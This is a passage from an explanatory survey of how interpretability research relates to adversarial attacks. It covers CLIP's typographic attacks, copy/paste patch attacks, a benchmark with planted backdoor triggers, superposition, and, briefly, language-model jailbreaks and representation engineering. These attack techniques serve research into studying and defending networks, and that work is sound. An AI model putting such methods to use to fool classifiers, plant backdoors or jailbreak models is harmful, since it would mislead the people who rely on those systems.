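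Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. They also inspected 128 units by eye and judged 31% of them polysemantic, meaning they responded to seemingly unrelated things.

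The weight from one of these units to a class shows how much the unit counts towards that class. A unit for water that isn't blue counted strongly towards "swimming hole", so turning the water blue should weaken that answer. With the water turned blue, the network answered "grotto" instead. Several other networks trained on the same photographs made the same mistake, which suggests that the bias comes from the data.

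Another unit counted towards "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's answer to "clean room", but this mistake did not carry over to the other networks. The difference between mistakes that carry over and mistakes that don't resembles the one between features and bugs in the dispute over adversarial examples. When Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted objects, the igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, but changing "street" to "fire escape" worked less reliably.

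Mu and Andreas also tested a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One unit responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". In one pair, the first sentence said that three women were preparing a meal, and the second said that the ladies were cooking. Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first neither implies nor contradicts. The network answered "contradiction", as they had predicted.

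In the image network, accuracy was higher when units that a formula described well were active (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network, accuracy was lower when such units were active (−0.60), because a unit that a short formula describes well is probably using a shortcut. A unit that is easy to interpret can therefore indicate a weakness in the network.

These worked examples show that a formula can lead to a correct prediction, but not how often it will. A further objection, from *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023), is that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. For the image network, Mu and Andreas used the top 0.5%. A pasted object may raise a unit to a middling value, which the formula doesn't describe. La Rosa and colleagues proposed separate formulas for different ranges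 of activation.

A search that keeps only ten candidate formulas at each step can miss the one that best fits a unit's activations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses that problem. A better fit should help predict how a network can be fooled, but the fit alone doesn't show that it does.

### Written labels and the units of CLIP

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that OpenAI trained together to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image network and found units that respond to a subject in several forms. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man and spiders, comic-book drawings, and a picture of the word "spider". The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 units interpretable and another 18% polysemantic.

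If a written word activates the same unit as the object it names, writing the word on a picture should make CLIP classify the picture as that object. Goh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used to fit the classifier, adding text that altered 7% to 8% of the pixels. Before they added the text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

| Text added | Predicted class | How the researchers chose the text | Success |
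|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | From a unit | 95.4% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | From a unit | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | From a unit | 36.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | By trying short class names | 62.2% |

Only the first three rows test what the researchers learned from units, and their average success rate is 59%. They found the last by trying the names of ImageNet classes and keeping those that worked. The highest success rate for any text was 97%. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

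Knowing that CLIP can read is enough to predict that it might classify a chihuahua as a pizza if the word "pizza" is added to the image. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the tests once the team found that it used text to classify images. The attack with dollar signs is better evidence that studying units helps predict how a network can be fooled, because the added text isn't the name of the class. The researchers chose dollar signs after finding that a unit for piggy banks also responded to "price" and "cheap", though this attack was the least successful of the four.

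A catalogue of units can also miss much of the information a network has learned. According to OpenAI, CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city. They suspected that the information was encoded along a direction in activation space or in a more complicated structure. Mistakes that depend on such information would be hard to predict from single units.

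### Adversarial images that people can describe

Activation atlases and logical formulas both depend on a dataset. An atlas contains only activations from the sampled photographs, and a formula contains only concepts that people have labeled. Adversarial attacks can go beyond the dataset, but small pixel changes usually look like noise, so people learn little from them about what else might fool the network.

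Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made attacks that people could describe. They used the image generator BigGAN and altered the activations inside it instead of altering pixels directly. The alteration δ solves

minimise E[L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R]

Here A inserts the generated patch into a photograph x at location l after a random transformation t. C is the classifier under attack, y is the chosen wrong class, L is the loss, and R is a penalty that includes total variation. As in Olah's feature visualisation, averaging over random alterations favours patches that work in many settings, but the patch is meant to cause a misclassification.

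Patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured balls, so the researchers predicted that a traffic light would work too. Pasting one into a photograph of a bee changed the classifier's answer from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97%. This is evidence that the patches worked at least partly because of the balls, not just through some hidden pattern.

These researchers treated interpretability as the ability to predict which combinations of natural features will make a network fail. But their evidence was limited. For most predictions they tried up to ten natural objects, and they showed the six of the 50 photographs on which the change worked best. They called the evaluation a proof of concept.

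They also compared their method with one modelled on activation atlases. When they tried to make the classifier mistake Indian elephants for African ones, they found nothing useful to paste using feature visualisation, probably because the two classes share most of their features. The adversarial patches were more helpful because the search for them took the original class into account.

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the choice of images to paste. Their program makes adversarial patches, finds natural images that produce similar activations, tests these images on the classifier and keeps the most effective. It found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of, and in most cases the patches resembled the ones people had chosen. It also found that pasting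 a cat into a picture of an envelope made the network mistake the envelope for a carton.

The researchers ran a larger search on 5,000 pairs of classes that a ResNet-18 tended to confuse. In 963 pairs, the best natural patch worked on at least half of the photographs. When they tried to make the network classify clothing as traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches reached that rate. The atlas work used a different network, but these results suggest that its noodle and baseball examples were favourable cases.

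An automatic search finds more weaknesses, but it no longer tests whether a person understands the network, because the program finds what works by trial and error and people describe the results afterwards.

### A benchmark with planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of the mistakes an ordinary network makes, so these studies could not measure what a tool had missed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting the mistakes themselves. They retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a small share of altered examples, so that each of 12 triggers led to a particular wrong answer. Security researchers call such a flaw a trojan or backdoor. The retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

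| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the four flaws of this kind worked |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted patch | A smiley emoji leads to "bullfrog" | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| A visual style | The pattern of a jaguar's coat leads to "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82.0% to 100% |
| A natural object | A fork leads to "cicada" | 30.8% to 42.8% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any photograph. The rest worked only on photographs of one class, because some real mistakes need a combination of features.

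The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods on photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how closely each map matched the area of the patch and compared the result with that of an edge detector, the control Adebayo and colleagues had used in their sanity checks. Only occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus had used in 2013 and which works by covering parts of an image, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

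This scoring may slightly understate the maps' accuracy, since a network might recognise the emoji by its eyes alone, and a faithful map would then miss most of the patch. But the methods also had a large advantage because they were given photographs of the trigger, which someone searching for an unknown flaw would not have.

The other test covered eight methods that generate images from scratch and one that searches for natural patches. For each flaw, the researchers gave each method the wrong class that the trigger produced, then showed people the ten best images from that method. Participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Of the 1,000 participants, 100 were assigned to each method and another 100 saw the images from all nine.

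No method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Feature visualisation in Fourier space, the approach from Olah's 2017 article, showed no convincing success. The four best methods were two feature-level attacks, the automated search for natural patches, and visualising the output unit through a pattern-generating network like the one Nguyen and colleagues had used to make fooling images. Showing people the images from all nine methods worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

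Visualising units inside the network was less helpful than visualising the output unit for the wrong class. The researchers suggested that a network usually recognises a trigger through several units together, and that many of the units they visualised had little to do with the trigger. They also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, but it identified the triggers less well.

Casper and his co-authors had developed three of the four best methods, so a replication by another group would be stronger evidence for the ranking. Still, on a test of interpretability, methods from research on attacks did better than most of the tools built to explain networks, even on flaws that people could easily describe.

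### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Casper and colleagues conceded that planted flaws may be much easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of retraining tends to create a strong link between trigger and answer. The survey made the task easier still by giving participants the wrong answer to investigate and a list of eight possible causes. An engineer checking a real network usually has neither, so a tool that succeeds on the benchmark could fail in practice.

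A tool that fails on the benchmark might also be useful in practice, and Casper and colleagues did not regard failure as clear evidence that a tool has no value. Natural mistakes often involve related classes, such as frying pans and woks, so a person looking at an atlas can use what they know about kitchens to guess why noodles appear there. Such knowledge doesn't help with the benchmark's arbitrary pairings, such as an emoji and a bullfrog, which nothing else in the training data connects.

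The natural-object triggers probably most resemble real flaws. A network learns to link forks with cicadas in much the same way that an ordinary network learns to link forks with food, and these triggers worked about as often as the noodles did. The automated search also did well on the planted flaws and had found counterparts to the nine natural cases, which is some evidence that success on planted flaws carries over to natural ones. In both tests, however, the researchers specified which mistake the program should look for.

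A stronger test on natural flaws would have people write down their predictions before testing them and count every failed prediction. It would also need a comparison group that studies the network's ordinary errors without the tool. Casper and colleagues argue that, for someone who already has a dataset, looking directly at how the network handles it may work as well as using an interpretability tool. For example, Radford's observation that CLIP could read led to correct predictions without anyone examining a unit.

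## Superposition as a proposed common cause of unreadable neurons and adversarial examples

A shark's mouth and a baseball, which both activated the same detector in InceptionV1, at least look alike. Other units in that network seemed to respond to things with nothing in common. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described several in *Zoom In* (2020) and called them polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their description of one, which "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". When that unit is active, an observer can't tell whether the network has found a cat or a car.

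*Zoom In* also showed a car detector whose output seemed to spread across units in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog units for later layers to read back out, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay that withdraws this interpretation. They named the idea superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. If the hypothesis is correct, superposition could explain both findings of the 2013 paper, the units that are hard to read and the small perturbations that change the answer.

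### Five features in two dimensions

Features here are directions in activation space, not functions of the image. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough for them to know every feature in advance. It has no images. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network has to squeeze these into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover the original list:

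h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b) = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. The constants b can be negative, which removes small unwanted outputs. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Features in photographs are plausibly sparse too, since most photographs contain no snout or steering wheel.

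With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the trained network stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When the features are sparse, it can keep all five. The even arrangement is a pentagon, with directions of length 1 that are 72 degrees apart. Recovering a feature means taking the inner product of h with that feature's direction, so the output for feature 1, before the cut-off at zero, is

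x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅

If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The cut-off removes the negative outputs. Adding a constant of −0.31 to each output removes the two small positive ones, but also reduces the correct output to 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, the outputs before the constants are added are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50, so the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent.

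Sparsity makes such confusions rare. If each of the five features is absent 95% of the time, two or more appear together in only 2.3% of examples, compared with 81% if each is absent half the time. When features are sparse, overlap therefore does little harm on average, and it lets the network represent three extra features.

Elhage and colleagues confirmed that both the sparsity and the cut-off matter. A purely linear version of the network never used superposition and kept only as many features as it had dimensions. When a network with the cut-off had 20 features to store in five dimensions, superposition appeared as sparsity increased, beginning with the less important features. The network first stored features in antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions, and later in more crowded arrangements.

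### What the overlap gives an attacker

An attacker doesn't have to wait for rare combinations. If each feature's value can change slightly, by an amount δⱼ, the output for feature i moves by Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)δⱼ. Under an L2 limit of ε, the largest possible movement is

ε·√(Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²)

For the pentagon, the sum of squares is 1 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.10 = 2.5, so an attacker can move the output 1.58 times as far as in a network without overlap. With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0.063, 0.020, −0.051, −0.051, 0.020), which raises the output by 0.158. More than half of that increase comes from lowering features 3 and 4, which are unrelated to feature 1. Under an L-infinity limit, the factor is the sum of the absolute weights, 3.24.

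More generally, if n feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly through m dimensions, the L2 factor is √(n/m), the square root of the number of features per dimension. A hundred features in 20 dimensions would give a factor of about 2.24.

These factors assume that the attacker can make an absent feature negative, but features are never negative in the training data. If only feature 1 is present and the others can't go negative, the attacker can raise its output by a factor of only 1.09. Lowering that output remains easy, with a factor of 1.52, because raising features 3 and 4 reduces it.

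The pentagon's two units are also hard to interpret because each responds to several features. The first responds to the five features with weights 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, the same list as before, and the second with weights 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95. In this example, the overlap between features both makes the units polysemantic and makes the outputs easy to change.

Polysemantic units don't require superposition, as the research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose two features occupy two dimensions in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, so neither unit has a single meaning. But the directions are at right angles, so each output depends on only one feature and an attacker has no overlap to exploit. The note also lists nonlinear representations and combinations that do not break down into features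 as other causes of polysemanticity. An unreadable unit is therefore weak evidence of the overlap that would help an attacker.

### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

Elhage and colleagues reported preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples. For each output, they calculated the perturbation that would move it most, then took the worst case across all outputs. They compared this vulnerability with the number of features per dimension, which they estimated from the lengths of the stored directions:

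‖W‖²/m = Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖²/m

A stored feature has a length of about 1 and a dropped one has a length near 0, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. For the pentagon, the sum is 5, and dividing by 2 gives 2.5.

A fuller study from the interpretability startup Goodfire, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), repeated the measurement on networks with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. But Gorton and Lewis considered the original attack poorly suited to measuring total error because it targets a single output. For their main results, they added a little noise to avoid points where the cut-off hides the gradient, then took one gradient step with an L2 size of 10% of the average input.

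Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the share of features present in an example from 100% down to 10%. As features became sparser, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable. But vulnerability dipped where networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, with two opposite features in each dimension. The formula √(n/m) does not predict this dip, because it gives a factor of 1.41 for any even arrangement with two features per dimension. This may be because the formula leaves out the cut-off, which sets at least one of the two outputs in an antipodal pair to zero unless the constants are positive.

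They then reversed the experiment by training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked examples and measuring the superposition. At a given sparsity, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, features interfered about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The geometric pattern of the stored directions remained very similar.

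They suggest, as an intuition rather than a derivation, that ordinary training minimises the average interference between features, while adversarial training minimises the worst interference an attacker can cause. In the pentagon, for example, features 1 and 3 rarely occur together by chance, but an attacker can change both at once. Similarly, the guarantees of compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long sparse list from a few measurements, hold with high probability for random conditions but do not cover adversarial ones.

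Many of the robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others. If so, the number of features per dimension does not fully explain a network's vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues made a related argument in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). In synthetic tasks where they controlled how much features overlapped, superposition was enough to make networks vulnerable, and the arrangement of the features predicted which perturbations would work. Networks with similar arrangements should then share adversarial examples, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks. They reported that the findings also held in a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10.

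### Sparse autoencoders

In a network trained on real data, nobody has a list of the true features, so nobody can count how many it stores per dimension. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to estimate the features. Such a network rewrites the activations h of a layer as a combination of a few directions dⱼ from a large learned set:

f = max(0, Vh + c)

ĥ = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ + c′

Training adjusts the matrix V, the directions dⱼ and the constants c and c′ to minimise

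‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣⱼfⱼ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of f.

In the pentagon network, feature 3 alone produces the activations (−0.81, 0.59), so both units are active. An autoencoder that has learned the five directions can rewrite this as 1·d₃, which shows that only feature 3 is present. If the superposition hypothesis is right, this method recovers the features that a network has compressed into fewer units.

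It can do so only while features are sparse. When features 1 and 3 are both at 1, they produce (0.19, 0.59), which is exactly 0.62·d₂. The autoencoder would decode this as feature 2 alone, because one entry of 0.62 incurs a smaller penalty than two entries of 1. A better autoencoder could not avoid this mistake, because feature 2 at 0.62 produces identical activations. An attacker who controls the features could exploit this to imitate one feature with two others.

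The method's best-known early success was *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The model's neurons were less interpretable than these features. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's scale, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

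The reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when one layer's activations are replaced with the output of the best autoencoders then available. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The part an autoencoder misses may be very important to how the network works, and studying only the named directions would not reveal it.

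### Evidence from an image classifier

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of four ResNet-18 image classifiers. One had ordinary ImageNet training, and other researchers had trained the rest against L2 perturbations of size 1, 3 or 5. Each autoencoder had eight times as many directions as the layer had channels, and the TopK versions kept 8, 16 or 32 of them. (The channel counts that the paper gives, 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has 64 to 512.)

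| Network | What Gorton and Lewis changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Sparsity of the features | Vulnerability | Higher with more features per dimension, except for a dip at antipodal pairs |
| Toy | Ordinary or adversarial training | Features per dimension | Lower after adversarial training |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary or adversarial training | Autoencoder's reconstruction error | Lower in more robust networks |
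| ResNet-18 | Clean or attacked images | Number of active autoencoder directions | Higher for attacked images, by up to four times |

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network, so no row shows the effect of doing so. In the ResNets, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and even that test relies on the autoencoder's error as a measure of superposition.

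Gorton and Lewis use the autoencoder's reconstruction error because a network with more overlapping features gives the autoencoder more to reconstruct, which should raise the error. They said they could think of no change other than less overlap that would lower it, but adversarial training might also do so by concentrating the activations in fewer directions. If a layer's activations varied along only eight directions, all at right angles, an autoencoder allowed eight entries could reconstruct them almost perfectly, even though nothing in the layer overlapped. Adversarially trained classifiers are less accurate on clean images, so they may well discard detail in this way. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations of each network, which corrects for differences in scale but not for differences in the number of directions.

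The result in the last row fits the idea that attacks work by slightly activating many overlapping features. Attacked inputs activated 1.1 times the normal number of directions after the first layer. After later blocks, the ratio was 2, then 1.5, and finally 2 to 4, depending on the attack. However, the autoencoder might need more directions to represent any activations unlike its training data, whether or not an attack caused them. Random noise of the same size as the attacks would be a useful control.

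### Doubts about superposition as the main cause

Stephen Casper, who led the work on copy/paste attacks, has questioned the link, citing confounding, the measure of vulnerability, and evidence that deep, narrow networks are more robust.

The toy experiment is confounded because it changes superposition by changing the sparsity of the data. A network trained on sparser data sees fewer examples of each feature and faces different inputs when attacked, and either could affect its vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the inputs differ, but expect this to hide the effect of superposition. With fewer features active, more outputs stay at zero and block the attacker's gradient, so the sparser networks should look more robust. Gorton and Lewis also trained networks adversarially, which provides a better test because these networks differ in superposition from ordinary networks trained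 on equally sparse data. But adversarial training changes more than superposition, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect either.

The toy network has no classes, so vulnerability means an increase in reconstruction error, which need not change any decision. An image classifier could have a great deal of interference between features and still give the right label if the correct class scores far above the others. Gorton and Lewis's gradient attack is closer to standard practice than the 2022 attack, but it still measures reconstruction error.

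The evidence on width challenges the superposition hypothesis most directly. The hypothesis implies that narrow networks should be easier to attack, because a narrower layer has fewer dimensions and should need more overlap to hold the same features. Defenders can answer that a narrow layer may store fewer features instead of packing them more tightly, and that depth changes which features a network needs. This answer is hard to check without a reliable count of features in real networks.

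A simpler counterexample is the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on 3s and 7s in 2014. It has no hidden layer in which to store features, yet their attack fooled it almost every time. Superposition may still make networks more vulnerable, but it isn't necessary for an attack to work. Counting this case as superposition because the classifier packs hundreds of pixels into one score would make the term mean little more than adding numbers up, and the explanation would then be the same as the linear one.

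Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause, while conceding that their experiments can't show how much it contributes. They argue that it could account for several facts discussed in earlier sections:

- Perturbations look like noise because they activate many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target.
- Adversarial training lowers accuracy because reducing overlap leaves room for fewer features.
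- Robust networks are easier to interpret because their units have fewer meanings and less noise.

Other explanations cover the same facts, and these were known before the hypothesis, so they can't do much to favour it.

The experiment with shifted labels, in which networks learned the real classes from perturbations, is harder for superposition to explain. If an attack raises a "cat" output mainly by disturbing unrelated features, a network trained on the result should learn little about cats. Gorton and Lewis answer that the attacks combine interfering circuits that are each useful. They also explain transfer by saying that networks tend to overlap features that seldom occur together. This tendency could help explain the shifted-label result too. If features 3 and 4 are usually absent when feature 1 is present, lowering them is real evidence for feature 1. Part of the useful signal then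 comes from the data, much as Ilyas and colleagues claimed, and superposition explains how the network responds to it.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation of the cat-and-car unit

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then also at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that he and other researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He calls this view a working hypothesis. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes, he describes looking again at the pictures for the cat-and-car unit and asking what single thing they might have in common. His answer was a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

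Other images support this. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are better evidence than the original pictures, since "cat or car" would not predict a response to a pool table. The 2020 description also included cat legs, which a V shape explains less obviously. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

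He also rejects the interpretation of the car circuit. The combination of dog units would store the car only if later units read it back, and he says none do. He knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a unit that detects one feature comes to detect related ones during training. One language-model unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the unit only after training might think the things it detects were unrelated.

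Cammarata attributes the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 mainly to its architecture and to weak tools. With later improvements to the design, but the same size and training data, he reports that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser units, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had separate units for different kinds of car, but they did not appear to combine unrelated things in the same unit. This seriously challenges superposition, which predicts more arbitrary mixtures in smaller networks.

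In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations an observer includes and on what counts as one thing.

Counting poles separately also means the audit can miss superposition. A unit that responds positively to one feature and negatively to an unrelated one stores two features in one dimension, but the audit would count it as two poles with one feature each. Such antipodal pairs are the first kind of superposition to appear in the toy model.

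In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Hindustan Times reports that he now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. Both figures are for the same network, but they come from different tools and criteria. The 90% figure is for another network, and thezvi notes that the jump from 1.7% is not a like-for-like comparison.

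### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought Cammarata's definition of a unit with one meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about words, because a unit for "do it yourself" and "iy" has two meanings but a single history, so observers can reasonably call it monosemantic or polysemantic.

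Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also objected that understanding some of what a unit does doesn't guarantee that nothing important is missing, and that a harmless-looking unit could take part in something harmful when it is active together with another. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, who put the share of leading models' internals that researchers understand at under 0.01%.

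Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in those parts to zero for each input, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each unit. Given a description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the unit would respond to a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. The researchers concede that some units are polysemantic. Lewis, who co-authored the 2025 paper on superposition and attacks, is also an author of this one.

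Results from one model may not hold for others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction in a larger model therefore requires considering more neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

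Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream, but not in its neurons. The residual stream is a shared list of activations that passes from layer to layer, and the neurons write their results into it. She thinks compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that superposition in the neurons would create too much interference. If she is right, the same network could contain both Cammarata's readable units and overlapping directions.

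### What readable units would mean for attacks

If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, polysemantic units are no longer good evidence that image classifiers use superposition, and the proposed common cause loses much of its original support. The toy results would still hold, because the researchers knew those networks' features, but it would be less certain that real classifiers resemble those networks. If Linsefors is right, there could still be overlapping directions outside the neurons, and interference there could still help an attacker.

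Readable units would not make a network robust. Cammarata and Tigges mainly describe what units do when they respond strongly to ordinary inputs, but an attack can work by adding up many weak effects. In Goodfellow's linear explanation, such effects mostly cancel when their signs are random, but not when an attacker chooses the signs. Deleting weak activations on ordinary text tests something like the random case. It shows that these activations usually matter little, but not how much an attacker could do with them.

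The V-shape interpretation suggests a different kind of error. If the unit helps the network recognise cars, a pointed object in the right place might make the network label an image as a car, just as the stitching on a baseball made it label one as a shark. Such a mistake would be visible and easy to describe, so it would not explain why a change too small to see can alter the label.

Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 would allow a more direct test of the proposed common cause, because they differ in how readable their last layer is but have the same size and training data. If the property that made the units unreadable also made the network easy to attack, fooling the readable versions should take larger perturbations. If the readable versions are just as easy to fool, the two problems have different causes, at least in this network.

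## Reading and training the internal activations of language models

An attacker can't change text by a tiny numerical amount, as they can with the pixels of an image. A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The smallest edit to the text adds, removes or swaps one token, and one token can reverse the meaning, as "not" does in "this mushroom is not safe to eat". The norms that limited attacks on images therefore have no obvious counterpart for text, and researchers can't assume that a small change leaves the correct answer the same.

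An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but developers of language models worry more about replies the model should not give at all, such as instructions for making a weapon. They train models to refuse requests for such replies, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Researchers have no correct label to tell them whether a jailbreak has worked, so they often ask another language model to judge the reply. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked their judge by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful may have failed.

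After the embedding step, every layer of a language model works with continuous numbers, so researchers can again use gradients, norms and small perturbations. From 2023 on, interpretability and robustness researchers often worked on the same internal activations, especially those of the residual stream.

### Finding a direction from contrasting prompts

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to study a network's internals. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into parts and try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept, such as honesty, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it.

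Representation engineering takes the concept-based route. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, begin with pairs of prompts that are alike except for the concept. To study a behaviour, they use one prompt that calls for it and a reference prompt that doesn't. They record the activations h⁺ and h⁻ for each pair and compute

v = first principal component of the differences (−1)ⁱ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

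The first principal component is the direction along which a set of points varies most around its average. If all the differences pointed the same way, subtracting their average would remove what they share, so the method flips the sign of every second difference to prevent this. It typically needs between 5 and 128 examples. It can find the direction without labels, but the researchers used a few labels to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction means "more".

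Suppose a layer has two activations. They are (1.0, 0.9) for an honest prompt and (0.2, 0.3) for its dishonest partner, a difference of (0.8, 0.6). If other pairs differ in the same way, v is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. To read a new input, the researchers take the inner product h·v. Activations of (0.5, 1.0) give a reading of 1.0. They can also change the activations, using one of three operations:

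- h ± v, which strengthens or weakens the concept
- h + sign(h·v)·v, which amplifies whichever side of the direction the activations are already on
- h − (h·v/‖v‖²)·v, which removes the concept

In the example, adding v gives (1.3, 1.6) and a reading of 2.0. Removing the concept gives (−0.3, 0.4) and a reading of zero. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* describes the field as the same two steps, reading and control.

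Predicting honesty from a direction in a model's activations shows only a correlation, because the direction might track something that tends to accompany honesty. Zou and colleagues therefore also recommend changing the activations to see whether behaviour changes, removing the direction to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it to see whether that is enough to bring the behaviour back.

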